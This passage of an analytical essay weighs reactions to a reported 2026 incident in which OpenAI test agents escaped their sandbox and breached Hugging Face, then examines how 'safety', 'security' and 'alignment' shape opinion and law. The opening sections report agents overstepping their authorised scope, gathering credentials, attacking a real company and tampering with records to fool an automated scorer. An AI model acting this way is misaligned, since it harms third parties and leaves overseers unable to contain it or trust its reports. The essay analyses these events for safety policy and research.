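In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, took the breach as a sign that alignment isn't keeping up with AI's abilities. He warned that models that can escape their test environments would soon be able to do far more than steal the answers to a test. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, recalled that people used to dismiss predictions about AI by saying they would require magic, and that companies then got the necessary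 billions by ordinary means.

Newton also collected replies from people who dismissed such worries. Some called the breach a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the agents were repeating hacker stories from their training data. He answered that OpenAI had lost control of its models and hacked a partner, which would be an unlikely form of marketing, and that a company under attack won't care where the attacker got the idea. He accepted that attributing intentions to models can excuse the people who build them, but he thought a company could be responsible for models it doesn't fully control.

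Security experts gave a more careful version of the sceptical case. In CX Today's *Security Industry Warns OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Marks Beginning of the 'Auto-Hacking' Era*, Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future said that no model had spontaneously become malicious, because OpenAI had put models with strong hacking skills into a hacking test and reduced their safeguards. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

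This is a good correction to headlines about evil machines, but it doesn't answer people like Yudkowsky, whose argument doesn't depend on malice. METR found agents collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to any of them, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. That doesn't look like a drive for self-preservation, though many of them had concluded that their tasks were already lost, so by their own reasoning they gave up little.

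Other findings are less alarming. Some agents refused to join in. The agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

The breach is therefore good evidence that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but weak evidence about extinction. Suppose such an incident is twice as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. Someone who put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and someone who put it at 30% should raise it to about 46%. The ratio of two is invented, and people who disagree about doom would also disagree about the ratio.

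### Misconfiguration and authorised scope

Anthropic and Meta also had breaches during tests in 2026, and both attributed theirs to misconfiguration. The word implies that somebody got a setting wrong and that the remedy is to correct it. A wrong setting can explain how a model was able to get out, but it doesn't fully explain why the model did so.

Suppose a model is told that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, and a wrong setting lets it reach a real company. If it attacks the company believing this, it is still trying to do what its developer wants, so its intent alignment hasn't failed and "misconfiguration" fully explains the attack. If it works out that the company is real and attacks anyway, as OpenAI's agents did, misconfiguration is only part of the explanation.

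OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, was also described in several ways. Singal wrote that OpenAI withheld it because of "safety concerns", and thezvi called it insufficiently aligned in a headline. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. All three can be true, because the model's going beyond its scope is a behaviour, misalignment is an explanation for it, and safety is a reason not to release the model.

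The report about scope is the most useful to an outsider, because OpenAI could count and publish how often the model exceeded its permissions. "Safety concerns" could mean almost anything, and many people who read the phrase that September, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, probably thought of extinction.

### Whether solving one problem would solve the others

Solving alignment would have done the most to help with the other problems. An aligned agent would have reported an impossible task or any hole it found in the sandbox, so OpenAI could have fixed them. But until then, human attackers could still have used the hole. OpenAI also runs tests partly because it doesn't know how its models will behave, so it needs a secure sandbox before it can know whether a model is aligned.

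OpenAI learned how its agents had cheated and communicated during training largely because it investigated the breach. If better security had kept the agents in their sandbox, the alignment problem might have gone unnoticed, and training might have continued to reward the same behaviour. OpenAI also cannot keep its products in the same kind of sandbox, because many customers want agents that can use the internet.

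Making the test more reliable would remove one situation in which the agents misbehave, but not their tendency to misbehave, which could reappear when customers sometimes ask for something impossible. Reliability and alignment aims can also conflict. An engineer who wants to measure hacking skill accurately should remove every impossible task, while an alignment researcher might keep a few, in a secure sandbox, to see what the agents do when they get stuck.

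System safety engineering is the field that most plausibly includes the other three, because it treats misaligned agents, weak containment and broken tasks as possible causes of harm. A system safety engineer could have told OpenAI not to run the test until its agents would give up on an impossible task, but someone would still have had to work out how to train them to do that.

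## Whether the choice of words changes opinion and policy

In 2025, the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes for testing advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. People who think vocabulary shapes policy can cite both cases, but each government may have chosen the new name to match a policy it had already changed.

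### What the two institutes dropped and kept

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute in November 2023. The institute planned to test models for dangerous uses such as help with weapons, harm to society (including biased outputs and discrimination), weak safeguards and loss of human control. Keir Starmer's government announced the new name on 14 February 2025 and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

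Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". This was a slight exaggeration, since the institute dropped bias as a topic and added a team on crime. But it kept its research on loss of control and, despite a new name that few people would associate with alignment, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

The American institute changed more. In 2023, the Commerce Department asked it for standards for safety, security and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and facilities for studying new risks and known impacts. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and still tests whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or with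 biological and chemical weapons. It now also looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. The announcement didn't mention authenticating content or studying known impacts.

Neither case isolates the effect of changing a word. The United States had a new president, which could explain both the new name and the new duties. Britain had the same government before and after the change, and the work changed less there.

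### "Safety" as a partisan word

Three days before Britain renamed its institute, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He added that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety, and said American AI must stay free of ideological bias. A month later, Wired reported that the American institute had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the agreement it sent to research partners and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead.

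In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order says Americans will need "reliable outputs" from AI and that ideological bias can distort them. This gives "reliable" a political meaning that it doesn't have in engineering.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. While avoiding the word "safety", it also called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, which is much of what AI safety researchers do.

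Krueger and Dossier's writer disagree about most things, but both say that people came to associate "safety" with policing what chatbots may say. The official documents support this, at least for politicians. British ministers mentioned freedom of speech when they dropped the word, which suggests that they expected some people to connect the two.

There is much less sign of this among voters. Gallup found that 80% of American adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. The question combined safety and security, so it's unclear which of them people supported. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults eight months after Vance's speech and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If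 It Means Falling Behind China)*, Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than Democrats were, but that may have nothing to do with the word "safety".

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 69% wanted the government to focus on safety review and 19% on AI opportunity when asked to choose, a contrast close to Vance's. The poll also allows a rough comparison of "safety" and "security". Mandatory safety testing before release was supported by 71%, and national-security testing by the federal government by 59%. Support for the safety version was also higher among Republicans, at 72% to 65%, though one might expect "security" to appeal to them more.

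But the two questions differed in more than that word. The national-security question, as the AI Policy Institute (2026) published it, described government experts working with AI companies to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and it didn't call the tests mandatory. Republicans supported this testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, but the poll had only about 340 Republicans. If it had about as many Democrats, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be around ten points, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance.

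In a cleaner comparison, the poll offered voters an identically worded ban on local data centres against two different alternatives. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails, so changing the alternative moved support by 19 points.

### Noise and attackers

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, computer scientists at Ohio State University define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

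In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Interference on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a number that Bob can recalculate from the message he receives. Suppose the message is an order to pay £250, and the checksum is the sum of the digits, 7. If interference turns the 5 into a 6, the digits add up to 8 and Bob knows something is wrong. But a thief who changes the amount to £950 can also change the checksum to 14, and Bob will notice nothing. The checksum is only a safety measure. For security, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, so that the thief can't calculate a new one.

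The two kinds of failure can cause each other. A hacker who takes over a car can make it crash, and a model that treats everything it reads as trustworthy is easier for an attacker to manipulate. A repair can also create a new weakness. The distinction is still useful because a developer that tests its model only against accidents learns little about how the model would perform against an intelligent opponent.

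The British government made a different distinction. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, security mainly means protecting an AI system from people, while the government also uses the word for protecting people from criminals and terrorists who use AI. By the Ohio State definitions, much of the AI Security Institute's work on loss of control is safety research, because nobody intends the harm.

These definitions are also hard to apply to an AI agent that attacks somebody, because the adversaries they list are human, such as criminals, spies and disloyal employees. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was a safety failure for OpenAI, which didn't intend the attack, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because the break-in was deliberate. A reporter could accurately use either word, depending on which company's failure she was describing.

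### Reading about extinction

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The participants were American in February and June, and half American and half British in May.

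Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one only about existential risks, one only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one only about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content and not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

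The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

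One result does suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of such a result by chance was 0.051, just above the usual limit. In June, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about existential risk. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is small, and the true effect could be zero.

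The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Rating scales also let people rate every risk as worrying. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures too, which come closer to forcing a choice, but their short article reports only the ratings.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post whose author takes extinction risk seriously, accepts Hoes's finding but objects to how she announced it. The post calls her phrase "sci-fi doom" totally inappropriate, though it adds that any bias the phrase revealed would have made her less likely to reach this conclusion.

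The experiments tested readers, but critics like Lennard also worry about newspapers, executives and legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, likewise says the finding weighs against a simple theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

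### The same facts in different language

Critics often object to journalists describing AI as if it were a person, because words like "think" and "decide" may make readers overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by changing the language of a text while keeping its substance. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how large models think and make decisions, while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

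The researchers recruited 900 Americans and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages, written in one of the two styles, about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

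Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the text had an effect than if it had none, or the reverse. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that the text had no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured no difference between the styles, and one was inconclusive.

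People who read the Doomsday packet came to think worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and had no comparison group for these readers, so the questions may account for some of the drop in confidence. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI.

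Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. Their experiment supports this for a single sitting of under an hour, but it can't show the effect of reading for years that AI "thinks" and "decides". They also say that even a small effect could matter if it reached a large population.

Campaigners have also tested messages, and their results, too, mostly concern substance rather than wording. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least. The team works for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so it had a practical reason to find out. The study predates Coxon's resignation, which drew much more attention to extinction, though that attention may not become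 lasting political pressure.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. The two sets of messages made different factual claims, so readers may have been responding sensibly to new information rather than to the wording.

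In July and August 2026, a research firm held focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to a speech about AI as they listened. The July version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to fear a catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach, and both liberals and conservatives found the danger much more plausible. Most hadn't heard of the breach before.

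Conservatives in these groups also preferred specific measures, such as requiring AI companies to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general. This preference may reflect substance as well as wording, because a specific measure tells people what the government would do. Someone who distrusts bureaucracy may reasonably accept a reporting rule and reject an open-ended promise to regulate. Engagious also changed other parts of the speech between the rounds, and focus groups are too small and informal to measure the size of an effect.

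### Experiments on the terms themselves

Few experiments have varied the terms people use for AI or for work on its dangers. In an early American survey, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, randomly assigned people the term "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which applications used it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes an experiment that used ten names for decision-making software to explore how the name affects the properties people attribute to the software, such as complexity. It concludes that terminology matters and that people could use it strategically. Both experiments varied names for the technology rather than names for the effort to make it safe.

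One experiment did test a word from this debate. John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy, cited by Hou and colleagues, studied whether people judge the AI in a car differently when it is labelled "trustworthy" or "reliable". The labels made no overall difference to how people judged the product.

Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* reports pilot studies that measured how much people like the phrase "AI safety". In one, described in *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, about 1,200 British people rated terms on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Across the pilots, people generally liked AI safety more than broad ideas such as effective altruism, and they liked longtermism least. This suggests that "safety" is an attractive word, but the studies compared AI safety with other causes,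 not with other names for the same cause.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that comes closer to politics, a conjoint study in which people judge imaginary policies that differ in several features at once. Some of the proposed regulations aim to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", and others aim to strengthen technological innovation. They also vary in whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. This design can measure how much a law's stated purpose matters to people, but not whether they would react differently to one purpose under two names, because safety and innovation are different purposes.

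There is also some evidence that wording affects experts, since the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a higher median estimate when the question mentioned losing control. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects more broadly that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity. He says he declined to take the survey because many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The AI Impacts results can't test his objection, because both wordings raised the possibility of extinction. A test would need to ask a separate group of researchers an open question about what worries them and count how many mention extinction.

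No experiment seems to have compared "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI alignment" as names for the same programme. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether readers take an argument less seriously when somebody calls its author a doomer, though many people in this debate are confident they know the effect in both cases.

### Defining the harm

Legislators can avoid some of these arguments by defining a harm and attaching duties to it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does this with the term "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological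 or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, including the risk of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. Officials can enforce this without believing that AI could cause human extinction, because the requirement also covers much smaller disasters. They also don't have to decide whether a weapon is a matter of safety or security.

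The definition also excludes many harms. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate, unrelated incidents, none of the incidents would reach the threshold. Discrimination doesn't count, however many people it affects. The hospital agent that bought a region's antibiotics wouldn't count even if 60 patients died, because it stayed under its managers' control and buying medicine isn't a crime. People who think AI safety should cover every harm have lost this argument in California, although nothing in the law states that the excluded harms aren't safety problems.

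The European Union's AI Act uses a much broader term, "systemic risk", for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If hundreds of hospitals used the same model and their agents all hoarded antibiotics, a regulator could argue that this was a systemic risk. Large-scale discrimination could also qualify, since freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right.

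The act lists "safety" among the things that systemic risk threatens but doesn't define the word, so some of the old ambiguity remains. A voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025 narrows the term in practice. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of these closely resemble risks on California's list.

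Definitions like these determine who has to do what, but people still have to judge how probable a harm is. California has defined how large a catastrophe must be, as Khlaaf and Myers West wanted AI companies to do, but it hasn't set a limit on the probability. A developer that thinks a disaster is very unlikely can therefore conclude that the risk isn't "material", while one run by people who fear extinction might decide that the same model's risk is.

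Whether the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face must be reported under SB 53 may depend partly on the meaning of "deception". The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the breach, so it wouldn't qualify on that ground. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with their records to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

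### A shared vocabulary

Some experts would rather agree on standard terms. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society about what the field of AI security should do next. At a workshop, 14 of them scored possible projects for importance. Seven others judged how hard each would be, and the authors combined the scores into a measure of cost-effectiveness. A standard taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of terms and how they relate, came ninth for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important projects.

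The specialists evidently thought that agreeing on terms would help a little and take little effort. According to the agenda, researchers, funders and officials use words like "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness" in different senses, and so miss chances to work together. "AI security", for instance, can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security. The agenda includes no example of a decision that went wrong because of such a misunderstanding.

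The agenda proposes workshops between research communities, surveys of how people use the terms, guides for journalists and officials, a search for ambiguous words in existing laws, and a public glossary of competing definitions. It also proposes testing whether new definitions improve people's understanding. Several of the authors work for a company that sells security testing and could profit from other recommendations in the agenda, though it would probably make little money from a glossary.

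Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising terms too early, because some disagreements about words reflect disagreements about ideas. Christiano and Wei Dai, for example, understood each other's definitions of "alignment", so a glossary could have recorded their disagreement but not resolved it.

The experts may find even "security" hard to standardise. Two papers that set out to clarify the vocabulary draw the boundary between safety and security in different places. Gekker and colleagues use "security" for everything that involves both cybersecurity and AI, including writing safer code with AI and containing AI agents that attack the computers they run on. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would put an agent's unintended misbehaviour under safety.

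### What would settle it

Experiments have shown that reading about AI catastrophe can change people's opinions immediately afterwards, and that support for a policy depends heavily on the alternatives. They haven't shown that the names of the policies matter. It is plausible that "safety" has become a liability with conservatives, that calling people doomers discredits their arguments, and that vague terms lead officials into bad decisions, but so far people have only asserted these claims.

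The simplest test would give everyone the same description of a government testing programme, including its powers, budget and list of harms. Researchers would randomly assign people to see it called either an AI safety programme or an AI security programme, then ask whether they supported it. If true support were 60% under one name and 65% under the other, the researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a five-point difference between the name change's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats, they would need about 11,700 people in all. That is far more than a typical opinion poll includes, which may be why nobody knows whether "safety" is a partisan word. Larger versions could also test "alignment" and "reliability".

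Testing "doomer" would be just as easy. Participants would all read the same argument about AI risk and say how sound they found it, but the introduction would call its author an AI researcher for half of them and an AI doomer for the rest. The study could also include an argument about a mundane fault, such as a hole in a sandbox, to see whether the label made people doubt that as well.

Surveys of the public can't show how words affect institutions, but an experiment with officials could. Researchers could give several hundred legislative aides and procurement officials descriptions of the same test results for a model. Some descriptions would say the model was "aligned" or had "passed red-teaming", while others would say only what the developer had done. Participants would decide whether to approve the model for a particular job and what further evidence to demand. If those who saw the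 technical terms approved it more often and asked fewer questions, that would be good evidence for Khlaaf and Myers West's fear that borrowed words can get an unsafe system into use.
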